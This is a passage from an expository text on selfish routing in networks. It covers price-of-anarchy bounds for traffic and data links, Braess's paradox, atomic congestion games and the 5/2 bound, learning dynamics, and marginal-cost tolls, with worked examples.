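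A network of two parallel roads reaches this bound. The first road has the delay function d that gives β at loads x and y, the second has the constant delay d(x), and the total traffic is x. At equilibrium everyone uses the first road, at a total cost of x · d(x). Moving all but y of the traffic to the second road saves y · (d(x) − d(y)), which is a fraction β of that cost. So the price of anarchy on these two roads is 1/(1 − β), and a network with more links or journeys cannot have a higher one.

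For polynomials with no negative coefficients, β is largest for the highest power alone. The bounds are:

| Highest power in the delay functions | Share of drivers on the narrow road at the optimum | Average trip at the optimum (hours) | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |

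For large p the bound grows like p/ln p. The fourth power matters most in practice, because transport planners usually model a road's travel time as a constant plus a multiple of x⁴, a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads. With that formula, the total travel time of selfish drivers on any network is at most 2.15 times the minimum possible.

The result covers total delay. If only the longest trip counts, the worst case grows with the size of the network. The two-road example needs a road with constant delay, but Roughgarden shows that many parallel roads, or many long separate routes, can replace it as long as some link takes time even when empty. If every link takes no time when empty, the upper bound still holds but may be higher than the actual worst case.

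Braess's paradox also gets worse with steeper delays, and here the size of the network does matter. If x^p replaces x on Braess's network and p is large, the trip takes little more than an hour without the shortcut and two hours with it. When all users make the same journey, closing k links can shorten the trip by at most a factor of k + 1, and Roughgarden describes networks that reach this factor for every k. When there are two different journeys, adding one link can lengthen trips by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

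Data links are the other important case. If a link behaves like an M/M/1 queue with capacity u, its delay is 1/(u − x). This rises without limit as the load approaches capacity, so no single bound covers all such networks. Roughgarden assumed that the total traffic R is below the capacity u of the smallest link, and found that the price of anarchy is then at most

(1 + √(u/(u − R))) / 2.

Pigou's arrangement again gives the worst case. One link is a queue with capacity u, and the other has a constant delay of 1/(u − R), the queue's delay when it carries all the traffic. At equilibrium all the traffic uses the queue, and the total delay is R/(u − R), which equals s² − 1 where s = √(u/(u − R)). Setting the derivative of the total delay to zero shows that the optimum leaves the queue with spare capacity √(u(u − R)). Each link then contributes s − 1 to the total delay. The ratio of the equilibrium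 total to the optimal total is therefore (s² − 1)/(2(s − 1)) = (s + 1)/2, which is the formula.

Suppose packets can take either a queue that handles 1 packet per millisecond or a link with a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds, and 0.9 packets arrive per millisecond. At equilibrium every packet takes 10 milliseconds. At the optimum, about three quarters of the packets use the queue and take 3.2 milliseconds, while the rest use the other link, for an average of 4.8. The price of anarchy is about 2.1. If the fixed delay is reset to match the queue's delay when it carries all the traffic, the price of anarchy is 1.2 at half load and 5.5 at 99 percent load.

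### Twice the traffic, or faster links

Roughgarden and Tardos also found a guarantee that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. If the delay functions are continuous and never fall as traffic increases, the total delay at equilibrium is at most the lowest possible total delay with twice as much traffic on every journey.

To prove it, let x be the equilibrium and y any flow that carries twice the traffic. Let each link's new delay be d_e(x_e) for loads up to x_e and its ordinary delay above that. Every route's travel time is then at least the equilibrium travel time between its endpoints, even on an empty network. The total travel time of y under the new delays is therefore at least 2C(x).

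The change of functions raises the delay only on links where y_e is below x_e, and there by at most d_e(x_e). It therefore adds at most x_e · d_e(x_e) to the cost of y on each such link, and at most C(x) in total. The true cost of y is therefore at least 2C(x) − C(x) = C(x).

The guarantee is tight on the two roads with delays 1 and x^p. With twice the traffic and a large p, the optimum sends slightly less than one unit along the narrow road, with almost no delay, and the rest along the wide road. Its total delay is close to 1, the total delay of the original equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker for a smaller increase in traffic. If y carries only 10 percent more traffic than x, the same argument shows only that the total delay of x is at most ten times that of y.

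The theorem can also be read as a statement about faster links. Suppose an engineer replaces every delay function d(x) with d(x/2)/2. Selfish users on the new links then split among routes in the same proportions as half as many users would on the old links, because halving every delay does not change which routes are fastest. The total delay is also the same in both cases, because twice as many users each spend half as long. By the theorem, this is at most the minimum total delay for the full traffic on the old links, so selfish users on the new links do at least as well overall as perfectly coordinated users on the old ones.

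For an M/M/1 queue the new delay is 1/(2u − x), the delay of a queue with twice the capacity. Doubling the speed of every link therefore reduces delay at least as much as finding and enforcing the best routes. In the example with 0.9 packets per millisecond, every packet would use the doubled queue and arrive in 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 under optimal routing on the old links.

This interpretation suits roads less well. For a road with delay ax + b, the new function is ax/4 + b/2, so the trip must take half as long even on an empty road. Doubling the number of lanes just changes the delay from d(x) to d(x/2). The theorem then guarantees only that the selfish drivers' total time is at most twice the old optimum.

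### Light and heavy traffic

The worst cases occur only at particular levels of traffic. Suppose that Pigou's narrow road takes x hours when x thousand drivers use it. With up to 500 drivers, all of them take it, which is optimal. Between 500 and 1,000, it would be optimal for the additional drivers to take the wide road, but they take the narrow one, and the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 4/3. Above 1,000, the additional drivers take the wide road, which is again optimal. The total waste stays at 250 hours while the total travel time grows, so the ratio falls to 8/7 with 2,000 drivers and 1.03 with 10,000.

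*When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) proves that this pattern holds on every network. If the delay functions are polynomials and each journey keeps a fixed share of the traffic, the price of anarchy tends to 1 both as traffic vanishes and as it grows without limit. The light-traffic case is simple when each journey has one quickest route on the empty network, because everyone takes that route in both the equilibrium and the optimum. In heavy traffic, the highest powers in the delay functions dominate. If all delays were multiples of the same power x^p, each user would add p + 1 times their own delay to the total on every link, and the equilibrium would be optimal for the same reason as with delays of the form ax. If the powers differ and the links are parallel, almost all the traffic ends up on the link with the lowest power in both the equilibrium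 and the optimum.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues conclude that under heavy traffic selfish routing is not the real cause of delay, and that elaborate tolls would gain little over letting drivers choose. This is right about the price of anarchy, but that ratio can fall while the average user's loss grows, if delays grow faster still. Take two parallel links with delays x and x². With 100 units of traffic the price of anarchy is 1.008, and the average user loses 0.7 units of time. With 10,000 units the price of anarchy is only 1.0009, but the average user loses 8.7.

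The price of anarchy does not have to approach 1 as traffic grows if the delay functions are unusual enough. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues constructed three parallel links with delays x^p, x^p(1 + ½ sin(ln x)) and x^p(1 + ½ cos(ln x)). These functions are smooth and, for p of 2 or more, curve upwards like ordinary congestion curves, but their growth fluctuates in a pattern that repeats each time traffic rises by a factor of about 535. The price of anarchy fluctuates too, and stays above some fixed value greater than 1 at every level of traffic. Real delays are unlikely to behave like this.

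A more realistic exception arises when traffic grows faster on some journeys than on others. If Pigou's two roads always carry 1,000 drivers while traffic elsewhere in the network grows on roads that take no time, the price of anarchy remains 4/3 however heavy total traffic becomes. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues used the Bureau of Public Roads formula with proportional growth and calculated a price of anarchy of only about 1.005 for typical traffic in a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

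Between the two extremes the ratio goes up and down, with sharp corners. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, located these corners when the traffic on every journey can vary separately. They assumed that each link's delay is either constant or strictly increasing, along with some standard smoothness conditions. The ratio then changes smoothly except on thin surfaces in the space of possible demands, and it can have a corner only where some route comes into use or drops out of use at equilibrium. With affine delays, these surfaces are flat and finite in number, and half an equilibrium flow is optimal for half the traffic. So wherever drivers start or stop using a route at equilibrium, the optimum does the same at exactly half the traffic. On Pigou's roads, for example, the optimum begins to use the wide road at 500 drivers, and the drivers begin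 to use it at 1,000.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, with affine delays, the price of anarchy within any region where drivers use the same set of routes reaches its maximum on the region's edge, where the set is about to change. One of their examples has three towns, A, B and C. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take x minutes when x cars use them, and a direct road from A to C takes 90 + x. Thirty cars want to go from A to B, thirty from B to C, and fifteen from A to C. At equilibrium, all fifteen go through B. This puts 45 cars on each short road, so the trip through B takes 90 minutes, the same as the direct road when empty. If the fifteen took the direct road, they would need 105 minutes, but the other sixty would need 30 instead of 45. The total would fall from 4,050 minutes to 3,375, the lowest possible, so the price of anarchy is 1.2. The example is on the edge of a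 region because a little more traffic would bring the direct road into use.

The ratio is hard to judge from the traffic on one journey because its corners can come from route changes by drivers travelling between other pairs of places. Wang and colleagues found such corners on the Sioux Falls network when they varied the traffic between one pair.

### Users who settle for nearly the best route

Real users rarely know the delays exactly, and many will not switch routes to save a minute. Suppose users accept any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the double-traffic theorem then weakens only slightly. The total cost is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the optimal cost of routing twice the traffic. This factor is about 1.22 if users tolerate a 10 percent longer trip.

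Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, use a chain of Pigou networks to show how far the cost of an approximate equilibrium can be from that of the exact one. Suppose the chain has ten pairs of roads, each with a wide road that takes an hour and a narrow one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. At equilibrium everyone uses the narrow road all ten times and needs ten hours. If the drivers instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the wide road in a different pair, every narrow road carries 90 percent of the drivers and takes 0.9 hours. Each trip then lasts nine times 0.9 hours plus one hour, or 9.1 hours, while a driver who used only narrow roads would need 9. Everyone is within about 1 percent of the quickest route, but each trip takes 9 percent less time than at equilibrium.

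On a single pair of roads, a tolerance of 1 percent can save only about 1 percent. The chain saves more because a detour that adds 11 percent to one stretch adds only 1 percent to the whole trip. A navigation app could use this tolerance to spread drivers over the network without adding much to anyone's trip.

For polynomial delays with highest power p, Cheng and Jiang proved that a small tolerance ε can lower or raise the total travel time by a fraction of up to about √(pε), regardless of the size of the network, and that some games reach these limits. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the total travel time can be up to 8.6 percent lower or 11 percent higher than at the exact equilibrium for affine delays, and about 17 percent lower or 24 percent higher for fourth powers, as in the roads formula. A forecast that assumes exact equilibrium can therefore be off by much more than the drivers' own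 errors.

Unlike the price of anarchy, the harm depends on the shape of the network. A series-parallel network is built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, as in the chain of Pigou roads. Braess's network is not series-parallel, because its shortcut connects the middles of two parallel routes. For a single journey on a series-parallel network, users who tolerate a delay of ε can raise the total cost by a fraction of at most ε. They may also lower it by about hε, where h is the number of links on the longest route. On networks that contain Braess's shortcut, the increase can be of the order of √ε even when no route has more than three links.

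## Route choice by a few users with whole units of traffic

A computer that sends a large file over a lightly used link changes the delay for other users, whereas a single driver in a large crowd does not. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein note in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* that data networks generally avoid splitting a transfer between paths, because the receiver would have to reassemble the packets. Users who each choose one path for all their traffic are playing a finite game, in which selfish choices can do more damage than in a crowd. With affine delays the price of anarchy rises from 4/3 to 5/2, and with steeper delays it rises much further.

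### Why an equilibrium exists

Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every finite congestion game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof uses a potential, the sum of d(1) + … + d(n) over all resources, where n is the number of users on a resource and d(k) is its delay with k users. When one user switches strategy, the potential changes by exactly the change in that user's own delay, so any choice of strategies that minimizes the potential is an equilibrium.

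Suppose three users each choose between a link that takes 4 minutes times the number of users on it and a link that always takes 10 minutes. The potential is 30 when nobody uses the first link, 24 when one user does (4 + 10 + 10), 22 when two do (4 + 8 + 10) and 24 when all three do (4 + 8 + 12). If everyone starts on the ten-minute link, the first user to switch saves 6 minutes and the second saves 2, and the potential falls by the same amounts. The third user would take 12 minutes instead of 10 after switching, so the moves stop with two users on the first link, where the potential is lowest.

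The total delay at that point is 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 minutes. With only one user on the first link, it would be 24. The potential does not reflect this difference because it sums the delay each user would face on joining, one after another, and leaves out the delay that later users add for earlier ones.

The potential guarantees that the users reach an equilibrium, but not that they reach it quickly. Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that the number of moves can grow exponentially with the number of users, even when delays are affine and no matter which user moves next.

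The proof also requires users of equal size. The sum d(1) + … + d(n) is the same whoever joined last, so any user who leaves can count as the last arrival. If a lorry counts as two cars, a lorry followed by a car contributes d(2) + d(3), but a car followed by a lorry contributes d(1) + d(3), so the sum depends on the order of arrival. Affine delays still guarantee an equilibrium in pure strategies for users of unequal size, but other delay functions may not. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018) cites a proof that deciding whether a given game has such an equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist.

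### Parallel links and the fullest link

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou started with the simplest network, m identical links between the same two points. The delay on a link equals the traffic on it. Each user sends a fixed amount of traffic over one link, which they may choose at random. The group's cost is the expected traffic on the fullest link, not the total delay.

Two users with one unit of traffic each choose between two equal links. At the optimum they use different links, and the largest load is 1. If each user picks a link by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by switching, because the other is equally likely to be on either link. They choose the same link half the time, so the expected largest load is 1.5, which is 3/2 times the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that this ratio never exceeds 3/2 for two equal links, whatever the number of users and the sizes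 of their traffic.

The proof starts from the fact that a user's expected delay on the best link is at most the average of that user's expected delays on all m links. Each user's expected delay is therefore at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum, or 1.5 times for two links. This also limits how much traffic a user can expect to meet. Two users can both be on the fullest link only if they share a link, so the probabilities that each is there add up to at most 1 plus the probability that they share. Combining these limits and summing over pairs of users gives a bound of 3/2 on the price of anarchy for two links.

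With m links and m users of one unit each, everyone picking a link uniformly at random is again an equilibrium. This is the same as throwing m balls into m bins. The chance that a given link gets k users is about 1/(e · k!), so the fullest link has roughly k users, where k! is about m. This k grows like log m / log log m. The fullest link usually has five or six users when there are a thousand links and eight or nine when there are a million, while the optimum is one user per link. Other researchers later proved that no equilibrium on identical links is worse than this one by more than a constant factor.

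Each user's expected delay in this equilibrium is 2 − 1/m, slightly less than twice the optimum, however many links there are. The growing ratio applies only to the unluckiest user's delay. It comes entirely from the lack of coordination, because one user on each link is also an equilibrium.

When two links have different speeds, the ratio can rise to the golden ratio, about 1.618. Suppose one link handles 1.618 units of traffic per second and the other handles 1, and two users have 1.618 units and 1 unit to send. If the larger user takes the fast link and the smaller user takes the slow one, both finish in one second. If they swap links, the larger user needs 1.618 seconds. Moving to the fast link would put 2.618 units on it, which also takes 1.618 seconds, so the larger user has no reason to move. The smaller user finishes in 0.618 seconds and has no reason to move either.

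### The 5/2 bound for affine delays

For general networks, researchers usually go back to measuring total delay. In 2005, Awerbuch and colleagues and, independently, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* proved that the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2 for users of equal size and affine delays. This bound holds for any number of users and any network.

Let z_e be the number of users on resource e at an equilibrium and y_e the number at the optimum, and let C(z) and C(y) be the respective total delays.

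At the equilibrium, no user gains by switching alone to their optimal choice. After such a switch, each resource e in that choice would have at most z_e + 1 users. The user's equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum of a(z_e + 1) + b over the resources in their optimal choice.

Now add this up over all users. Exactly y_e users have resource e in their optimal choice, so

C(z) ≤ the sum over all resources of y_e · (a(z_e + 1) + b).

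The 1 is the difference from the proof for a large crowd, where a driver who switches adds nothing to the load. To deal with it, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used an inequality that holds for all whole numbers y and z from 0 up:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Applied to each resource, it gives C(z) ≤ (5/3) · C(y) + (1/3) · C(z), and so C(z) ≤ (5/2) · C(y).

Multiplying the inequality by 3 and moving everything to one side gives 5y² + z² − 3yz − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0 this is z² ≥ 0. For y = 1 the left side is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is never negative when z is a whole number. For y of 2 or more, the left side is positive for every z. The two sides are equal only when y = z = 0, or when y = 1 and z is 1 or 2. A game that reaches 5/2 must therefore have one user on each resource in use at the optimum and one or two at the equilibrium.

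Christodoulou and Koutsoupias constructed such a game, with three users and six resources. The delay on each resource equals the number of its users, and each user has a short and a long choice:

| User | Short choice | Long choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, h1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| 2 | g2, h2 | g3, h1, h3 |
| 3 | g3, h3 | g1, h1, h2 |

If everyone takes the short choice, each user is alone on two resources and has a total delay of 2. If everyone takes the long choice, each g has one user and each h has two, so each user's delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If user 1 switched to g1 and h1, they would share g1 with user 3 and h1 with both of the others, for a delay of 2 + 3 = 5. The same holds for the other two users, so nobody gains by switching, and the price of anarchy is 5/2.

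Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also drew this game as a road map on which three travellers make different journeys. With two users, the worst possible ratio is 2. If all N users have the same options, the worst possible ratio is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 1.6 for two users and 2.29 for ten, and approaches 5/2 as N grows.

Awerbuch and colleagues allowed users to have different amounts of traffic and found that the price of anarchy is then exactly (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618. In their proof, the equilibrium conditions give C(z) ≤ √(C(z) · C(y)) + C(y), where C(z) is the equilibrium cost and C(y) is the optimal cost. Setting r² = C(z)/C(y) gives r² ≤ r + 1, so r is at most the golden ratio and the price of anarchy is at most its square.

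These bounds are for total delay, and one user can do far worse than the average. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias described a traveller who must cross ten links in a row, where the delay on each link equals the number of users on it. At each link, nine local users can either take the same link or make a detour of ten links that nobody else uses. If all the locals take the direct link, each has a delay of 10, the same as on the detour, and the traveller has a delay of 10 × 10 = 100. If they all took the detours, their delays would still be 10, but the traveller's would fall to 10. Total delay is about 10 percent higher in the first case (1,000 instead of 910), but the longest trip takes ten times as long. With N users, this ratio between the longest trips can grow like √N.

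### Users who learn instead of reaching an equilibrium

The proof of the 5/2 bound uses the equilibrium only once, to say that no user gains by switching to their optimal choice. The rest holds for any outcome. Roughgarden turned this observation into a general method. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

the sum over users of i's cost after switching alone from s to i's choice in s* ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

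At an equilibrium the left side is at least C(s), so C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s*) if μ < 1. Congestion games with affine delays are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the bound is again 5/2.

The bound also covers users who never settle down. Suppose the same users play over and over, changing their choices in response to what happened before. A user has no regret if, in the long run, their average cost is no higher than it would have been under the best single choice, repeated every time against what the others actually did. Several simple learning rules guarantee this whatever the other users do. If nobody has regret, each user's average cost is at most the average cost of always making their optimal choice. Adding this up over the users and applying smoothness in every round gives

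average C ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · average C,

apart from an error that vanishes as the rounds go on. The average cost of learning users with affine delays is therefore at most 5/2 times the optimum, although they may never reach an equilibrium and need not know anything about the network.

The same argument works for a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator, such as a navigation service, draws an outcome at random from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each user only their own route, and nobody gains by disobeying. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) had already proved the 5/2 bound for this case directly in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*.

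Having no regret is a weaker condition than being willing to follow a mediator's advice, as one of Roughgarden's examples shows. Four users each choose one of six links, numbered 0 to 5, and the delay on a link equals the number of users on it. In each round they occupy either the three even links or the three odd ones, with two users on one link and one on each of the other two, and they use all such arrangements equally often over time. Each user's average delay is 1.5 and would also be 1.5 if the user always took the same link, so nobody has any regret. But if a mediator assigned these arrangements, a user told to take link 0 would know that link 1 was empty and would switch to it, where the delay would be 1.

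Roughgarden proved that, for any set of allowed delay functions, smoothness gives the exact price of anarchy over all congestion games with those functions. Across these games, the worst long-run average total delay of learning users is therefore no worse, relative to the optimum, than that of the worst pure equilibrium. This can fail for a narrower class of networks. On parallel links with affine delays, for example, the total delay at a pure equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum, but the two users who toss coins over two links have an expected total delay of 3 instead of 2, a ratio of 3/2.

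Smoothness also gives bounds when users are only nearly satisfied. If no user can cut their delay by a factor of more than 1 + ε, the ratio for affine delays is at most 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), which is 2.89 when ε is 10 percent. Users who move one at a time tend to reach a tolerable outcome long before they reach an equilibrium. If the user with the most to gain always moves next, the number of steps at which the cost is noticeably above the bound grows only in proportion to the number of users and to the logarithm of how far the potential starts above its minimum.

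In the continuous case, the total delay at equilibrium is never more than the optimum for twice the traffic, however steep the delays are. In finite games, the same is true for affine delays when the optimum routes two copies of every user, but Awerbuch and colleagues found that no fixed multiple of the traffic guarantees this for all polynomial delays.

### The best equilibrium

In the game with three users, the optimal outcome, where everyone takes the short choice, is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Some other games have no optimal equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved that with affine delays, the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 1.6 times the optimum.

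Their proof looks at the equilibrium with the lowest potential instead of looking for the cheapest one directly. With affine delays, the potential is half the total delay plus half the sum of (a + b) · n over all resources, where n is the number of users. Because the potential at this equilibrium is no higher than at the optimum,

C(z) + the sum of (a + b) · z_e ≤ C(y) + the sum of (a + b) · y_e.

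They added this to the equilibrium condition from the proof of the 5/2 bound. For whole numbers, zy + 2y − z is at most z²/8 + 2y², so the sum gives 2C(z) ≤ C(z)/8 + 3C(y), and therefore C(z) ≤ (8/5) · C(y).

They also constructed games in which the ratio approaches 1 + 1/√3, about 1.577, as the number of users grows, and later work showed that this lower figure is exact. In these games the inefficient choice is best for each user whatever the others do, and a tiny extra charge on the alternative makes the inefficient choice the only equilibrium. A mediator cannot help then, and experience only leads users to that choice sooner.

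### Steeper delays

When delays are polynomials, the loss in finite games grows much faster than in a crowd. *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions* (2011) quotes the exact values, which Aland and colleagues proved. Let p be the highest power and let Φ be the number for which (Φ + 1)^p = Φ^(p+1). For users of unequal size, the price of anarchy is Φ^(p+1). For users of equal size, if k is Φ rounded down, it is

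((k+1)^(2p+1) − k^(p+1) · (k+2)^p) / ((k+1)^(p+1) − (k+2)^p + (k+1)^p − k^(p+1)).

| Highest power | Large crowd | Finite game, equal users | Finite game, unequal users | Best equilibrium, equal users (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2.62 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 | 9.91 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.5 | 47.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 268 | 277 | 5 |

The last column follows from the potential. With powers up to p, the total delay is at least the potential and at most p + 1 times the potential, so the equilibrium with the lowest potential has total delay at most p + 1 times the optimum. A designer who can steer equal users to a good equilibrium therefore gains far more with these delays than with affine ones. The p + 1 bound fails for users of unequal size, because *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* proves that even their best equilibrium can have a total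 delay that exceeds the optimum by a factor exponential in p.

The figures are so high because one more user raises the delay by a large factor when there are few users. On a resource with delay x⁴, a second user raises the delay from 1 to 16. A construction by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias shows the effect with three users and nine such resources in three groups of three. At the optimum, each user takes one whole group and has a total delay of 3. At the bad equilibrium, each user takes two resources from every group, and no two users leave out the same one. Every resource then has two users, so each user's total delay is 6 × 16 = 96, which is 32 times the optimum. This is an equilibrium because a user who switched alone to a whole group would have a total delay of 16 + 16 + 81 = 113.

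The shape of the network also affects the price of anarchy here, unlike in games with very many small users. In *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, Hao and Michini (2023) proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2^(p+1) − 1 when users of equal size all make the same journey over a series-parallel network and travel times are polynomials of degree p. For p = 4 the bound is 31, compared with 268 for finite games in general.

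### How believable the worst case is

In the three-user game, each user's cost is 5 and would still be 5 after switching. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any congestion game that reaches the price of anarchy for its class, every user is likewise indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their optimal one.

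The stability margin S measures how firmly users prefer the equilibrium. It is the sum of the extra costs each user would have by switching alone to their choice in the optimum, divided by the total cost at the equilibrium, C(s). A larger margin means a smaller loss. The users' costs after switching add up to (1 + S) · C(s), so by smoothness the bound falls from λ/(1 − μ) to λ/(1 − μ + S). For affine delays this is 5/(2 + 3S). Hill and colleagues replaced this earlier bound with a linear program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly, which gives lower figures for some delay functions and also covers games with tolls. They conclude that the worst equilibria are probably rare, and that users can avoid them by randomising between choices that cost them the same.

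*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying learning. It proves that the bad equilibrium in the three-user game, where everyone takes the long choice, is where the potential is highest, so users who gradually adjust towards lower-cost choices move away from it. The two choices cost a user the same if both of the others take the long one, but the long choice costs 2 more for each other user who takes the short one. The long choice is therefore never better, and it becomes worse as soon as one other user switches. If user 1 switches, their own cost stays the same, but user 2 can then cut their cost from 5 to 3 by switching too, after which user 3 can cut theirs from 6 to 2.

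This is a good reason not to expect a loss of exactly 5/2, but losses can be large even when users are not indifferent. Suppose the delay on g1, g2 and g3 is twice the number of users instead of equal to it. If everyone takes the long choice, each user's delay is 2 + 4 = 6, and a user who switched alone would have a delay of 4 + 3 = 7. At the optimum each user's delay is 3, so the price of anarchy is still at least 2. The equilibrium also survives occasional mistakes, because the long choice remains better as long as each of the other users takes the short one less than a sixth of the time. With fourth powers, the users of the nine resources would each have 18 percent more delay if they switched alone, and their delay is still 32 times what it needs to be. In the games behind the 1.577 bound, users may prefer the bad choice only slightly, but they will still learn it because it is best whatever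 the others do.

Piliouras and colleagues also question the guarantee for learning users. They constructed games with affine delays in which users with no regret, in every round, choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other users do. The 5/2 bound still holds in these games, but having no regret is evidently a weak test of sensible behaviour. The researchers chose the learning rules to produce this result, so it does not show that ordinary learners would behave this way.

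Users can also fail to meet the no-regret condition. Piliouras and colleagues found that a large crowd that responds strongly to recent delays may never settle, and that its average delay can then be 2^p times the optimum on symmetric networks. For example, if there are two identical roads with delay x^p and everybody keeps switching to whichever was empty last time, every trip takes 1 instead of the optimal (1/2)^p. Each driver would have done better by staying on one road, so these drivers have regret and the guarantee does not cover them.

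The 5/2 bound requires that neither a nor b in the delay ax + b is negative, but a real delay can have a negative b. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs a second for each task and a second to cool down between tasks. With x tasks the delay is 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive for every possible load. If all six resources in the three-user game have this delay, each user's total delay is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 seconds at the bad equilibrium and would be 3 + 5 = 8 seconds after switching, so this time every user strictly prefers not to switch. At the optimum each user's total delay is 2 seconds, so the ratio is 3.5.

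With steeper lines, the ratio of the delay at an equilibrium to the lowest possible delay has no upper limit. In one game, two users each choose A or B. Each has a delay of 1 if the first takes B and the second A, w if the first takes A and the second B, and w + 1 if both make the same choice. For any w above 1, the outcome with delay w is an equilibrium, and the ratio is w. Affine delays on four resources are enough to produce this game. For example, one of the resources can have a delay of 1/2 for one user and w + 1/2 for two.

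The condition that b is not negative matters because it ensures that doubling the number of users at most doubles the delay, whereas going from one task to two on the machine triples it. The 5/2 bound is therefore safe for a road whose travel time is mostly the time it takes when empty, but it may not hold for a resource that barely delays one user and is blocked by two.

The ratio also depends on constants that have no effect on behaviour, like the hour of ordinary driving added to Pigou's roads. For the game with A and B, Piliouras and colleagues calculated where learning users end up from random starting points, and found that the average cost is at most twice the optimum. They could make this average ratio as high as they liked by subtracting a constant from each user's costs.

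## Tolls that lead a large crowd to the optimal routes

In a large crowd of small users, the right toll on each link removes all the waste of selfish routing in any network. This theorem does not cover how much drivers pay in tolls, and it assumes that the road authority knows the traffic, the delays and the value that drivers place on their time.

### The marginal-cost toll

Let y be an optimal flow, with traffic y_e on link e. One more driver on that link spends d_e(y_e) there and also delays each of the others by the slope of the delay function, d_e′(y_e). The marginal-cost toll equals the total delay to the others,

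t_e = y_e · d_e′(y_e).

As in Knight's argument, the toll is measured in time.

With these tolls, the optimal flow y is an equilibrium. Suppose the authority moved a small amount of traffic δ from one route to another for the same journey. Total travel time would change by δ times the difference between the routes' full costs, where the full cost of a link is d_e(y_e) + y_e · d_e′(y_e). Because y is optimal, no such move can lower the total, so no route in use has a higher full cost than another route for that journey. At y, the full cost of a link equals its delay plus its toll, so every driver is on a route with the lowest combined delay and toll.

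These tolls cannot produce a worse equilibrium. A fixed toll acts like extra length on a road, so each link's delay is still the same in all equilibria. The traffic on a link can differ between equilibria only if its delay is the same at both loads. On such a link the slope of the delay is zero, and so is the toll. Drivers therefore pay the same total tolls in every equilibrium, and the total delay is the same too. Roughgarden credits Pigou with the idea of this toll and Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten with the proof.

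If the delay has the form ax^p + b, the toll is p · a · y^p, which is p times the delay that congestion causes each driver on the link. Transport planners use p = 4, so a driver who loses five minutes to congestion should pay a toll equivalent to twenty minutes.

On Pigou's narrow road, where the slope is 1 and the optimal load is 1/2, the formula gives the half-hour toll that splits the drivers evenly. On Braess's network, the optimum puts half the drivers on each of the two congestible roads and none on the shortcut, so the toll is half an hour on each congestible road. Either old route then costs 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 hours in delay and toll, and so does the shortcut, which uses both tolled roads. If anybody used the shortcut, it would cost more than the old routes, so nobody does, and every trip takes an hour and a half.

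### Who gets the money

As Knight's argument showed, whoever collects the toll on Pigou's roads gets the value of all the time it saves. If the authority divides the revenue equally among all the drivers, whichever road they took, each is better off than without the toll by the equivalent of 15 minutes. The toll is then only a transfer. It becomes a real loss if the authority cannot return the money, or if, instead of paying money, drivers give up something nobody else receives, such as time spent waiting at a barrier.

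In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) studied how far tolls can reduce delay plus toll for drivers who all make the same journey. If delays are affine, marginal-cost tolls never leave drivers better off than no tolls.

The proof compares the network with a second one whose links have delays 2ax + b. The tolled optimum is an equilibrium on the second network without tolls, because adding the toll a · y to the delay ay + b gives 2ay + b. If only half the traffic uses the second network, divided in the same proportions as in the original free equilibrium, each link has the same delay as in the original, since 2a · (x/2) = ax. This is therefore an equilibrium with the same travel time as the original. Adding the other half of the traffic cannot shorten the trips, because when everyone makes the same journey, the travel time at equilibrium never falls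 as traffic grows. So a tolled trip, counting both time and toll, costs at least as much as a free one. The argument also works when every delay has the form ax^p + b with the same p, which includes the planners' formula if they use the fourth power for all roads.

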